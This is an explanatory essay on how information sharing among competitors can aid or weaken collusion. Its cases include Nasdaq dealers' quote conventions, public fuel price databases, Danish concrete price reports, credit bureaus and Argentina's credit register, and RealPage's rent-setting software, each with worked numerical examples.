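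Christie and Schultz (1999), in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, later studied 67 stocks whose dealers started using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped. The switch often took less than a day. Competition might explain a quick move to odd eighths, since one dealer's better price can force the others to follow. It is a less obvious explanation for why dealers would all give up the finer prices so quickly.

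The dealers' economists argued that collusion was "extraordinarily unlikely" given the market's structure, according to Cornerstone Research's *NASDAQ Market Makers Antitrust Litigation*. Collusion is normally harder with many sellers. In the simple model from the start of this account, however, 50 sellers can collude if each values next period's profit at 98 per cent or more of today's. When rivals can respond within minutes, a period lasts only minutes, and no dealer discounts the future by 2 per cent in that time. The model does not cover how so many dealers would settle on common terms, or the effect of newcomers, so the economists' objection remained partly persuasive until investigators obtained the dealers' phone recordings.

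### What the investigators found

In *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996), the Department of Justice accused 24 securities firms of fixing prices. Its investigators had taken more than 225 depositions and listened to about 4,500 hours of traders' calls.

They described a two-part convention. A dealer whose own spread was 75 cents or more posted prices only in even eighths. A dealer who wanted to use odd eighths first had to narrow its spread to 50 cents or less, which was riskier because the dealer might have to buy shares when it wanted to sell. The SEC found that before May 1994, dealers followed this convention in more than 80 per cent of the US stocks on Nasdaq's main list. In the most active stocks with the wider dealer spreads, odd eighths appeared less than 1.6 per cent of the time.

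Traders enforced the convention by telephone. One testified that he would ring an offender and ask, "would you please close your spread?" Another, new to the job, mistakenly moved a quote by an eighth, got a call from a rival firm asking why, and corrected it. Some calls were abusive. Dealers also refused to trade with firms that kept breaking the convention. This could hurt those firms, since dealers relied on each other for orders and for help selling unwanted shares.

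The screen made all this easy because, as the Justice Department noted, every dealer's quote was immediately visible, so rivals could spot deviations and respond at once. A Nasdaq trader could read the offender's name on the screen, rather than having to guess at secret price cuts from lost customers as Stigler's colluding sellers did. Witnesses said the convention had existed for at least 30 years, longer than Nasdaq itself, so the screen did not create it. None of them could say how it began. Firms taught it to junior traders as professional good manners.

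The government found no evidence of a deal in a "smoke-filled room", but it argued that the habit had become an illegal agreement because dealers knowingly followed it and punished those who didn't. The firms settled without admitting to such an agreement. In 1998, 37 brokerages paid $1.03 billion to settle a separate lawsuit by investors.

The settlement left the screen unchanged but barred the 24 firms from agreeing on quotes or spreads, and from punishing dealers who offered better prices by harassing them or refusing to trade with them. Each firm had to record and listen to 3.5 per cent of its traders' hours, up to 70 hours a week, and officials could arrive unannounced to listen in. Firms could still set their own quotes, and parallel quotes alone could not prove a violation.

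The SEC took action against the NASD, which operated the market. The NASD had known about the convention by 1990 but had not properly investigated it, and the SEC blamed dealers' influence over the association's regulatory work. The NASD accepted a censure without admitting the findings, gave outsiders a majority on its main board and committed $100 million over five years, mostly to improve surveillance.

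### Letting customers onto the screen

The SEC also changed which prices appeared on the screen. A limit order is a customer's offer to buy or sell at a stated price or better. Before 1997 a dealer could keep such an order to itself, even if the price beat every quote on the screen. The Order Handling Rules, which Nasdaq began to implement after an SEC (1997) order that January, generally required dealers to display such orders. Dealers also had to make public the better prices they posted on systems like Instinet.

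Suppose dealers are quoting a stock at $20 bid and $20.25 ask, and a customer offers to buy 1,000 shares at $20.125. The next investor to sell 1,000 shares gets $20 a share if the dealer hides the order and $20.125 if the dealer shows it on the screen, a difference of $125. A phone call from an angry trader is not much of a threat to the customer who placed the order, who has no professional reputation to protect and doesn't need favours from other dealers.

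Spreads fell after the reforms. Weston (2000), in *Competition on the Nasdaq and the impact of recent market reforms*, found that changes in dealers' costs could not explain the fall and concluded that the rules had reduced dealers' excess profits. The gap between spreads on Nasdaq and on the New York Stock Exchange shrank greatly, and some dealers left the business, which is consistent with lower profits. The rules were probably not the only cause, because dealers had been using more odd eighths since 1994 and were now also under a court order.

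Anonymity may have helped as well. The Instinet comparison can't show whether it did, because dealers also had another reason to quote better prices there, since doing so did not change what they had to pay the public on Nasdaq. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) made a better comparison. After 1997, Nasdaq's screen showed some quotes under the name of an electronic order book instead of a dealer's name, and those quotes did affect the inside spread. These anonymous quotes used the finer price steps more often than quotes under dealers' names. Some of them came from customers rather than dealers, which could explain part of the difference, but the result fits the view that dealers had feared retaliation.

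### Five price databases

Investors could see Nasdaq's best quotes throughout the years of wide spreads. They could do little about them until their own orders appeared on the screen. Whether customers can use what they see turns out to matter in markets for petrol and concrete too, where customers can't post prices at all. The databases in these markets differed in what they showed and to whom:

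| Database | What rivals could see | What customers could see |
|---|---|---|
| Informed Sources, Australia, before its settlement | Each station's price, almost at once | Roadside signs, but not the full database |
| Informed Sources, after the settlement | The same, for retailers that still subscribed | The same data |
| Fuelwatch, Perth | The next day's price at every station | The same data |
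| Chile's fuel website, from 2012 | Current prices | The same data |
| Germany's fuel database, from 2013 | Current prices | The same data, through apps and websites |
| Danish concrete reports, from 1993 | What each firm actually charged, after discounts | The same data |

Informed Sources was the only one of these that began as a service for rivals. The company collected prices from Australia's large petrol retailers and sent them back in near real time. In 2014 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission took the company and several retailers to court over the service. *Informed Sources and the Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) describes how stations in Melbourne could use it to coordinate prices. A retailer that raised its prices could see within minutes whether the others were following, and could lower them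 again if they weren't.

Under the settlement, the company opened its data to consumers, and one retailer, Coles Express, gave up its access. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) compared pricing before and after these changes and found that margins rose, the opposite of what one would expect if the exchange had been softening competition.

Their explanation is that a retailer without live data can't answer every small price change, so it is in effect committed to its price for a while, and its rivals know this. A small example shows why this can raise everyone's prices. Suppose two stations have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If both choose prices at the same time, each charges 4 and earns 32. If one commits first and the other then responds, the first charges about 4.29 because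 it knows that its rival will respond to a higher price by raising its own. The second charges about 4.07. Profits rise to 32.1 for the station that committed and 33.2 for the one that saw its price and responded.

The settlement opened the data to drivers at the same time as the withdrawal, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Still, opening the data evidently did not outweigh the effect of the withdrawal. In a later theoretical paper, *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024) warn that removing only one participant from such a platform may not break up coordination among the rest.

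### Public data in Perth and Chile

Since 2001, Perth's petrol stations have had to send the next day's prices to Fuelwatch, a state government service. Fuelwatch publishes them in the afternoon, and each station must then charge its price for a full day. Unlike airlines, which could withdraw future-dated fares, stations can't withdraw these prices, so a station that raises its price alone will lose customers for 24 hours.

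In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) followed every station in the city for 15 years. For much of that time, the public data did not lead to stable coordination. Then, over about three years, the largest firms worked out a common pattern, and retail margins increased. BP, the market leader, ran what Byrne and de Roos call price experiments, trying out price changes until its rivals could predict them. The market settled on increases every Thursday and cuts of two cents a litre on the other days.

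Fuelwatch gave BP's rivals a complete daily record from which to learn the pattern. The study has no comparable market without Fuelwatch, so it can't show that the firms would have failed to coordinate without it. It does show that data can be public for years before firms learn to use it to coordinate, so an evaluation that stops after 12 months could miss the harm.

Chile offers a cleaner comparison because the government introduced its price website in stages. Stations had to report price changes within 15 minutes. Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, compared areas that already had the website with areas still waiting for it and found that disclosure raised margins by 9 per cent on average. If the margin is a tenth of the pump price, this increase would raise the price by a little under 1 per cent.

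Margins rose least, and in some places fell, in the areas where drivers searched for prices the most. Those areas also had higher incomes, so a policy meant to help consumers seems to have cost poorer drivers more than richer ones.

### Disagreement over Germany

German fuel stations have had to report every price change in real time since 31 August 2013. The Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, run by the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, passes the data to consumer apps and websites. Economists have disagreed about the effect. Dewenter, Heimeshoff and Lüth (2017) compared fuel prices across 27 European countries and concluded that the database had raised petrol and diesel prices in Germany. Horvath used data from 6,834 German stations in *Germany's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels* and found that margins fell by one to two cents a litre.

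The evidence now suggests that the database lowered German fuel prices. Researchers who compare national averages can easily mistake some other change in German prices for an effect of the database, whereas Horvath could look at individual stations and at margins. In *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets*, Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025) also found that the database had reduced prices, in contrast to Dewenter's earlier work. They used a newer method that gives more weight to the countries and periods that resemble Germany before the change. The same method showed no notable effect in France. In Austria, a 2011 law first lowered petrol prices, but later transparency measures more than reversed the reduction.

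In April 2026, Germany began limiting fuel stations to one price increase a day, at noon. The idea came from Austria, where studies of its effect had reached conflicting results, according to PYMNTS. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) compared the two weeks before the change in Germany with the two weeks after. The number of price cycles a day fell from eight to one, which made it easier for drivers to tell when to fill up, but average petrol margins rose by five to six cents a litre. Diesel margins did not change significantly.

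A likely reason is that stations are more cautious about cutting prices now that they can't reverse a cut until the next noon. The rule also lets all stations raise prices at the same moment. Two weeks is a very short time to judge a reform, and the study had no unaffected stations for comparison because the rule applied to every German station at once. If the result holds up, simpler prices helped stations more than drivers, and the gain to stations was several times the one or two cents that the database had saved drivers.

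### Danish concrete

The largest price increase came from the Danish competition authority's attempt to help buyers of ready-mixed concrete. Builders used to negotiate private discounts, and in 1993 the authority decided to publish the prices each firm actually charged for two grades in three regions. Average prices of those grades rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, according to *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997).

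They considered two other explanations, a building boom and a shortage of production capacity, and found that neither explained much of the increase. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few regions and no comparable group of unpublished prices. But concrete fits Stigler's theory closely. A supplier could once win a large order with a secret discount, but after 1993 its rivals could read about the discount, and so could every other customer, who would then want the same one.

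### Does it help if buyers can see the data?

The European Commission has good reason to be most suspicious of data that rivals see better than customers do, but giving customers access does not make the data safe. Buyers could see the data in Denmark, Chile and Perth, and prices or margins rose in all three. In Australia, margins rose after buyers gained access to the data.

Public price data helps a price cut attract more buyers, but it also lets rivals respond sooner. Suppose a cut brings a petrol station 40 extra customers a day and rivals take five days to respond, so the station gains 200 customers in total. If a new database lets rivals respond after one day, the cut has to attract all 200 in that day to be worth as much. An app that doubled the daily gain to 80 would be popular with drivers, but the station would still have less reason to cut its price than before.

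This helps explain why Chilean margins depended on how much drivers searched, and it may also explain why concrete prices moved so much more than fuel prices. Petrol stations display their prices on signs, so nearby rivals can already see them and learn only somewhat more from a database. Concrete suppliers had known very little about each other's discounts. Publication is probably most dangerous where it reveals prices that rivals could not see before and where buyers learn little they can use because they already get quotes from several suppliers, though a handful of markets is not enough to establish this as a rule.

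Buyers can also have good data and no way to act on it. Nasdaq's investors knew the best bid and ask, but their own dealer would have given them that price anyway, so they had little reason to reward the dealer who had posted it.

### When more information weakens a cartel

All of these cases rest on the assumption that information helps firms that want to collude, but it can also give them more reason to cheat. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018), Sugaya and Wolitzky noted that several real cartels took steps to hide their members' prices and sales from one another. They argue that a firm with better information can find a more profitable way to cheat.

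Suppose two firms agree to stay out of each other's home city. A firm that broke the agreement by selling in its rival's city would earn 100 on a busy day but only 20 on a quiet one. The rival would notice, the agreement would collapse, and the firm would lose future profits worth 80. If busy and quiet days are equally likely and the firm can't tell them apart, it expects to earn 60 from breaking the agreement, so it keeps to it. If a shared database shows it the rival's orders, it can wait for a busy day and earn 100, which is more than the 80 it would lose.

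Secrecy protects this cartel only because each firm can tell without the database when a rival enters its market. Nasdaq dealers used the screen to detect deviations. MIT News reported that Sugaya and Wolitzky accept that some transparency helps cartels. Their result applies best to firms that divide up customers or territories.

A cartel of builders in the Japanese town of Kumatori used secrecy in a similar way. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, studies how its members decided in advance who would win each public contract. If the others know that the chosen winner will bid 95, any of them can cheat by bidding 94. If the winner instead picks a secret bid between 85 and 95, a member who cheats by bidding 94 will probably lose the contract and still anger the group.

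A regulator can't assume that hiding data from rivals will always protect customers, because an operator that wanted to help a cartel might also hide some of it. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models an intermediary, such as a pricing program, that observes demand and chooses what to tell competing firms to maximise their joint profit. The intermediary's best policy is to report demand accurately when it is low but, above a certain level, to report only that it is high. The firms then can't identify the days with the highest demand, when undercutting would be most profitable. They charge one price on all high-demand days, and on some of those days it is higher than a monopolist would choose.

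## Pooling records about customers: credit bureaus

Lenders that use a credit bureau share information about their customers, mainly how those customers have repaid past loans, whereas fuel stations and concrete suppliers shared their own prices. A lender can learn a great deal about an applicant from the pooled records and, if the bureau is well designed, very little about rival lenders. Courts have mostly allowed the practice for that reason, though lenders have also found ways to abuse it.

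### What lenders file and who may read it

A credit bureau collects files from many lenders, matches entries for the same borrower and sells the combined report to lenders. Experian, Equifax and TransUnion do this with records about American consumers. They sell directly to banks and to companies that merge files from several bureaus and resell them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

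Some bureaus hold only negative information, such as missed payments and defaults. Others add positive information, which the research group PERC (2013) defines as the timeliness of all payments, often along with the type of account, its opening date, the credit limit and the amount owed. With negative data alone, someone who has repaid ten loans looks the same as someone who has never borrowed. Positive data lets lenders tell them apart, but it also helps rivals identify which customers are worth luring away.

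Every lender would like to read the others' files and keep its own private. Voluntary bureaus therefore usually require reciprocity: only lenders that contribute files may read them. *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form* (Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, 2021) describes this rule at PayNet, a US bureau for loans and leases on business equipment such as trucks and copiers. A lender that joins must share its past, current and future contracts. PayNet takes the data directly from the lender's own systems, audits it, checks it against public filings and other lenders' reports, and expels lenders that misreport.

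In return, a member can buy the report on a particular applicant or customer, with the payment history of each contract and a credit score. The report leaves out the lenders' names and the interest rates. Members can't download files in bulk, search them by industry or region, or see which reports other lenders have bought. Without these limits, a member could search for every trucking firm in the Midwest with a perfect payment record and, in effect, get its rivals' customer lists.

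### What a private file is worth

Suppose 20 per cent of borrowers default and repay nothing, and an outside lender can't tell in advance which ones will. If it lends $1 to each of 100 borrowers, only 80 repay. To recover its $100, it must ask each borrower to repay $1.25, not counting the cost of its own funds. In general, if a share q of borrowers default, the break-even repayment per dollar lent is 1/(1 − q).

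A bank that has dealt with the same 100 people for years knows which 80 are sound. It needs only $1.00 back from each of those 80 but can charge $1.24, because the best outside offer is $1.25. Economists call the extra 24 cents an informational rent. If every lender can read the bank's files, several will offer sound borrowers close to $1.00 and the rent disappears, while the other 20 people may get no loan.

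The outsider's position is worse than this, because its applicants include a larger share of bad borrowers. The bank turns down the 20 bad borrowers, so all of them look elsewhere, while many of the good ones stay where they are. If half the good borrowers approach the outsider, it faces 40 good applicants and 20 bad ones and has to charge $1.50. At that price fewer good borrowers will come. If only 20 do, half the applicants will default and the break-even repayment rises to $2.00. This problem, called adverse selection, can keep a new lender out of a market. The bank can then charge its good customers as much as they are able to pay.

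### Whether sharing makes lenders compete

*Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Pagano and Jappelli, 1993) models why a bank might share its records even though it gives up 24 cents on every sound customer. In the model, banks gain more from sharing when the market is large and when borrowers are mobile and varied, since many applicants are then strangers. They gain less when they fear that the files will help new lenders compete. The model also predicts that sharing increases lending if adverse selection has driven safe borrowers out of the market. In the example above, a sound borrower whose project returns $1.20 for every dollar invested won't borrow at $1.25, although a loan at $1.10 would suit both sides.

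A bank may also want to limit its own power over its customers. Padilla and Pagano (1997), in *Endogenous Communication among Lenders and Entrepreneurial Incentives*, point out that borrowers have little reason to work at becoming better risks if they expect their bank to take the benefit through high interest rates. A bank that commits to sharing its files faces more competition later, but its customers work harder now and fewer of them default. In a 2000 model, the same economists showed that borrowers also repay more reliably when a default will damage their standing with every lender. This threat can be stronger if lenders share only defaults, because a borrower whose full file is good has less to fear from one bad entry.

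Sharing records can also soften competition. A bank that expects to profit from its customers later will accept a loss to win them now. Suppose each borrower takes out two loans in succession, and the bank learns from the first who is sound. Without sharing, it charges sound customers $1.25 for the second loan and earns 25 cents on each of the 80, or 20 cents per original customer. Competition for new customers then pushes the repayment on the first loan down to $1.00, because the bank recovers 80 cents on average from that loan and 20 cents from the next. With sharing, the bank expects no later profit, so the first loan costs $1.25 and a sound borrower's second costs $1.00. A sound borrower pays $2.25 in total either way, but with sharing pays more of it on the first loan, when a young household or firm is probably shortest of money.

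The banks break even in both versions of this example, but in some models they can profit from sharing. Thomas Gehrig and Rune Stenbacka argued in 2007 that when changing banks is costly for borrowers, sharing makes established customers less valuable, so banks compete less for new ones. Jan Bouckaert and Hans Degryse had earlier modelled a bank that discloses information about its customers so that its rival can poach some of them. A rival that expects to profit from poaching later has less reason to compete for customers now.

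PayNet offers unusually direct evidence because researchers can see each member's lending from before it joined. Liberti and colleagues studied 218 lenders that joined between 2001 and 2014, using the files of 20,000 randomly chosen borrowers. Before the launch, a typical borrower had about a 3 per cent chance of leaving its lender in any quarter, roughly half the rate for credit cards. Large lenders that relied on statistical models joined before smaller specialists, whose advantage was their own knowledge of borrowers.

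As more lenders in a market joined, borrowers switched more often and the market became less concentrated. Lenders that stayed out lost borrowers and market share, and the quality of their remaining loans fell, which pushed them to join. Citibank compared PayNet to a cash-machine network, where any bank that joins has an advantage over any that doesn't. Lenders may therefore soon feel they have to join a voluntary bureau, though the data can't show how a lender would have done by staying out for good, since every lender in the study eventually joined.

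Borrowers with good payment histories got more credit, and from more lenders. Those with poor histories did not, and their existing lenders moved credit away from them. These results are good evidence that sharing makes lenders compete harder for established borrowers with good records. They can't show whether sharing makes first loans more expensive, as the softening models predict, because PayNet doesn't collect interest rates.

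Comparisons between countries suggest something similar. Jappelli and Pagano, in *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults*, found more bank lending and lower indicators of default in countries where lenders share information through private bureaus or public registers. This is weaker evidence, since countries with credit bureaus may also have better courts or richer borrowers.

### Sharing facts and agreeing on credit

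For a century, American courts have allowed competitors to share credit records. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association et al. v. United States* (1925) concerned 19 companies that told their trade association each month which customers were at least two months behind with their payments, and by how much. The association circulated the names without comment. The government did not claim that the companies had agreed on who should get credit, and the Court found no sign that they had used anything but their own judgment.

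The same companies pooled records of their contracts to catch fraud. A builder could reserve all the cement for a specific job at a price that might fall but could not rise, and pay nothing until delivery. Some builders reserved the full amount from several manufacturers, so if the market price rose, they could buy far more cement at the old price than the job needed. No manufacturer could detect this from its own books. In 1920 the association found 1,392 padded contracts with more than 3.5 million surplus barrels, and manufacturers cancelled about 2 million of them. The Court thought the pooling was lawful because each company remained free to deliver the extra cement. It also allowed the reports to include contract prices. Given what happened to concrete prices in Denmark, sharing prices looks like the riskier part of the scheme.

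If the companies had agreed to refuse credit to everyone on the list, they would probably have lost. US courts treat an agreement between competitors on credit terms as price fixing, because an interest-free month to pay is worth as much to a customer as a small discount. But an agreement can be hard to prove, especially when lenders tell each other what they intend to do.

The Third Circuit faced that difficulty in *Burtch v. Milberg Factors, Inc.* (2011). The lenders were factors, finance companies that take on the risk that a clothing shop won't pay its suppliers. Suppliers usually can't sell to a shop that the factors have rejected. Factory 2-U, a discount chain with over 200 stores, went bankrupt in 2004 after factors cut its credit. Its trustee alleged that in at least 27 phone calls, factors had told each other their credit limits for the chain and whether they were approving or declining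 its orders.

The court upheld the dismissal of the case because the trustee had not alleged facts that made an agreement plausible. The factors hadn't acted alike. In April 2003, for instance, Wells Fargo was declining every order while GMAC and CIT were still extending some credit. The chain's poor results also gave each factor its own reason to cut back on credit. Still, the alleged calls went well beyond a list of overdue accounts, because a lender that learns a rival is about to refuse a customer learns about the rival's plans as well as about the customer.

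In Europe, a register that gave lenders this kind of information would face more legal risk. In *Asnef-Equifax v Asociación de Usuarios de Servicios Bancarios (Ausbanc)* (2006), a consumer association argued that a Spanish credit register would lead lenders to treat applicants the same way. The European Court of Justice replied that the register would reduce uncertainty about whether applicants would default, but not about how competitors would behave. The register's existence alone was not enough to infer a boycott of certain borrowers.

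The Court held that such a register would not normally restrict competition under three conditions. The lending market must not be highly concentrated, the files must not reveal lenders' identities, even indirectly, and all lenders must be able to use the register on non-discriminatory terms. The first two conditions are linked, because leaving out lenders' names does little to hide their identities in a market with only a few of them. If there are three lenders, each can recognise its own loans in a file and knows that any others came from one of two competitors.

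### Argentina's public register

The Court was probably right that a shared file does not by itself lead lenders to agree on anything. But a reform in Argentina showed that lenders can reduce lending to a borrower together without agreeing to do so.

Argentine banks must report every borrower's debts to the central bank, with a rating from 1 (safest) to 5 (riskiest). Until 1998 the central bank generally shared a borrower's file with other banks only if the borrower owed more than $200,000 in total or had a poor rating, because distributing the data was expensive. In April 1998 it announced that it would switch to CD-ROMs, which cost much less to distribute, and release the files of about 540,000 smaller borrowers. The full data came out around July. For about three months, banks knew they would soon see one another's ratings but had not yet seen them.

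Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2009), in *Public Information and Coordination*, compared firms just below the $200,000 threshold with firms just above it. During those three months, a firm's debt to a bank that had rated it a poor risk fell by 15 per cent. The reform meant that the firm's other lenders would soon see the rating and might withdraw, but it had not yet given the bank any new information about the firm.

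Suppose a firm owes a bank $110, and the bank can recover $80 by calling in the loan now. If the firm's other lender waits, the firm has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and repaying in full, so waiting is worth $88 to the bank. If the other lender calls in its loan, the chance drops to 30 per cent and waiting is worth only $33. So the bank will wait only if it is fairly confident that the other lender will too.

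When the ratings came out, even lenders that had rated these firms well sharply cut their lending to them. Firms whose files became public had 8 per cent less debt on average in the long run, and the effect appeared only among firms with more than one lender. Defaults also rose. The lenders were coordinating, because each acted on what it expected the others to do. This was hardly collusion, though, since they were trying to avoid losses and may have helped cause some of the defaults they feared.

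*Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation* (Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess, 2016) found that banks also changed the ratings themselves during those months. They downgraded good borrowers so that rivals wouldn't recognise them. In the lending example, a bank that labels a sound customer as doubtful can keep charging $1.24. Local banks, which tend to know their customers best, accounted for all of this downgrading. Banks also upgraded weak borrowers who had other lenders, presumably to stop those lenders from withdrawing first.

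The false ratings worked. After the reform, borrowers with a single bank and a top rating found it easier to get new loans, but those whose bank had downgraded them did not. Giannetti and colleagues suggest that manipulation limits how much good public registers can do. This may partly explain why several later cross-country studies found weaker benefits from public registers than from private bureaus, although Jappelli and Pagano had found that both were associated with more lending.

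Banks chose between a rating of 1 and 2 largely on their own judgment, whereas missed payments and bankruptcies determined who got a 4 or a 5. A bureau can check whether a payment was late much more easily than it can check an opinion, and this difference also matters for memory stores shared by AI agents. PayNet collects payment records rather than lenders' ratings. Liberti and colleagues say it prevents the kind of manipulation seen in Argentina through direct access to lenders' systems, audits and cross-checks, and the threat of expulsion or a lawsuit.

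### Errors, access and old entries

An honest lender can still file a wrong entry, and every lender that reads it may then refuse the same person. The applicants in *Dale v Veda Advantage Information Services and Solutions Limited* (Federal Court of Australia, 2009) alleged that this had happened to them. Lenders entered data in the bureau's database and extracted it electronically, without the bureau's intervention, so a mistake could reach other lenders before anyone at the bureau had looked at it.

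In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 allows a bureau to release a consumer's report only for certain purposes, such as a decision on a loan, an insurance policy or, with the person's written consent, a job. The Act also gives people the right to see their own files. A lender that refuses someone because of a report must say so and name the bureau, since applicants might otherwise never learn why lenders keep turning them down. When someone disputes an entry, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete anything it can't verify.

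These rights matter because errors are common. The Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 consumers check their reports from the three national bureaus and published the results in 2013. Of these consumers, 26 per cent identified at least one error that might affect their credit score, and 21 per cent got a bureau to change a report. For about 5 per cent, the correction raised their score enough that they might qualify for a cheaper loan. If that share held for 200 million people with credit files, about ten million of them might qualify for a cheaper loan if their errors were corrected. In a 2024 Consumer Reports study, 44 per cent of volunteers reported a mistake, but people who suspect an error are more likely to volunteer.

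The right to dispute an entry does little for people who have no file, such as many young adults and recent immigrants. A lender may treat them as poor risks because it can't tell whether they are. The Act protects individuals rather than companies, so a small firm with an error in its business credit file has to rely mainly on the bureau's own checks or a lawsuit.

Most negative entries must leave a consumer's report after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten. These limits are meant to give people a fresh start, whereas age limits on price data are meant to stop rivals from reacting to one another. Removing old entries makes the record less complete, and other borrowers may pay more as a result. Suppose the defaults of five of the 20 bad borrowers drop off the record, so lenders can't tell those five from the 80 good borrowers. If all five default again, lenders must charge each of the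 85 about $1.06 to break even, and good borrowers pay 6 cents more than they would with a full record. The real increase is probably smaller, because many people who defaulted seven years ago have since recovered financially.

In the EU, credit bureaus should keep data from a person's insolvency proceedings only as long as the public register does, according to Walker Morris' *Data protection considerations for credit reference agencies*. Otherwise, a private copy could still count against someone after the official entry was removed.

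## Handing decisions to a common supplier: rent-setting software

A credit bureau gives lenders facts about an applicant and leaves each lender to decide, but some shared suppliers also recommend a decision. When rivals use the same pricing supplier, it takes in data from all of them and tells each one what to charge, so they don't need to talk to each other or watch each other's prices. The best-known example is RealPage, a Texas company whose programs recommend rents to many of America's largest landlords. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and settled before trial, so much of the description of its software below comes from the government's account.

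### Why a shared supplier might raise prices

Shared pricing software can raise prices in three ways. It can pool private data, so that one landlord's signed leases help set a rival's rents. It can run the same algorithm for everyone on public data, so that prices move together even though landlords share no private information. The supplier can also press its clients to accept the software's recommendations, whatever data it uses.

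The two petrol stations from the Australian example show why it matters whether clients accept a supplier's recommendations. When the stations set prices independently, each charges 4 and earns 32. A supplier that wanted to maximise their combined profit would recommend 6, and each would earn 36. But if one station charged 4.50 while the other followed the recommendation, it would earn 40.50 and its rival would earn 27. Clients will therefore keep following high recommendations only out of trust, habit or pressure, or because they expect the supplier to respond if they don't. The supplier would notice, since it has both stations' data.

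A supplier may not want to recommend high prices. A client will pay no more for a program than the program adds to its profit, and a station is better off without a program that always charges 6, as long as its rival keeps using it. The economist Joseph Harrington modelled such a supplier in 2022 and found that it would design its program to make prices follow demand more closely, not to weaken competition. This raises the industry's profit but still harms customers. Suppose 100 tenants sign leases in summer and 50 in winter, all at $1,500 a month. If a program charges $1,600 in summer and $1,400 in winter, the average of the two rents is still $1,500, but the average tenant pays $1,533.

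A supplier knows who its clients are, so it could get around this difficulty by writing a program that sets a price of 6 when both stations use it and 4 when only one does. If both stations accept its prices, each earns 36 with the program and 32 without it, so the supplier can charge each a fee of up to 4. If landlords' software worked like this, rents should be higher where more neighbouring landlords use the same program.

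### How RealPage's software worked

RealPage had three pricing programs: YieldStar, its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which it bought in 2017. According to the Justice Department, YieldStar and AIRM used competing landlords' confidential records, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The programs pulled these records from the software that landlords used for tasks such as collecting rent and tracking repairs. LRO relied on competitor data that each landlord typed in, some of it confidential.

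RealPage's AIRM used one model to predict how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment, and two more to predict whether existing tenants would renew. It combined these predictions with other inputs to estimate supply and demand at the building, then recommended a rent for each floor plan (a group of similar apartments). A manager could accept the recommendation, change it, or let the program accept any price within certain limits. RealPage's pricing advisers helped landlords with prices and settings. The company also held user meetings where, the government alleged, competing landlords discussed pricing strategy.

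RealPage said that its software used anonymised rent data from many sources mainly to estimate how sensitive tenants were to price. This estimate could lead to competitive rents or very high ones, depending on whether it measured the response to a rent increase at one building or at all of them. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) gives typical figures. If one building raises its rent by 1 per cent, it loses about 4.8 per cent of its demand, because tenants can rent nearby instead. If every building does so, demand falls by only 1.9 per cent. A program that used the second figure to price each building would in effect maximise the landlords' joint profit. Outsiders don't know which kind of estimate RealPage's programs used.

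The government also objected to "guardrails", rules that overrode the model's normal output. One limited how far a recommendation could move in a day. Suppose a program lets rents rise by up to 5 per cent a day but fall by only 1 per cent. When demand weakens and the model calculates that a rent should drop from $2,000 to $1,800, the recommendation takes 11 days to reach the lower figure. When demand recovers, it returns to $2,000 in three days. Another guardrail raised the recommended rent once a floor plan reached its target occupancy.

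Landlords reportedly accepted 80 to 90 per cent of the software's recommendations. They may have done so because the software and its advisers discouraged independent decisions, or because they found the recommendations good.

### The company's defence

A lawyer for RealPage told ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation led to the first lawsuits, that the company's use of data had produced "lower rents, less vacancies, and more procompetitive effects". AAMD, a landlords' association, makes a similar case in *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*. It points out that the programs recommend rent cuts when apartments are empty, and that a landlord can never recover the rent lost on a day an apartment is empty.

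A landlord loses $60 for each day that an $1,800-a-month apartment is vacant. Holding out for an extra $50 a month earns the landlord $600 over a year's lease, but that gain is lost if the apartment stays empty ten days longer. Landlords would therefore pay for software that found the right rent quickly, even if no competitor used it. But a program that recommends rent cuts can still coordinate prices if the cuts are smaller or later than those competing landlords would have made on their own.

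### What happened to rents

In the most thorough study, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2026), Calder-Wang and Kim followed apartment buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, their data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. They searched archived surveys, press releases and social media by hand to find out which management companies had adopted which program, and when.

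Their first result supports RealPage's defence. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used pricing software charged less than similar buildings nearby and filled more of their apartments. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and filled fewer. Coordination alone would not have led landlords to charge less than their neighbours in a recession, so the software evidently helped them follow the market. Harrington's model also predicts this, however, so the result doesn't show that renters gained overall.

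Calder-Wang and Kim then found that buildings using a program charged higher rents and had more empty apartments where more of their neighbours used the same program. The number of neighbours using the other main program made no significant difference. These results are consistent with a program accounting for its other clients, but they could also arise if costs rose faster in some neighbourhoods than in others.

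To separate the two explanations, they estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments, and used this to calculate how many tenants a building would lose to each rival if it raised its rent. This let them work out what landlords would charge if each maximised its own profit, and if all users of one program maximised their joint profit. For the years before RealPage bought LRO, the assumption of joint profit maximisation fitted the data better, both among RealPage's users and among LRO's. They found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups.

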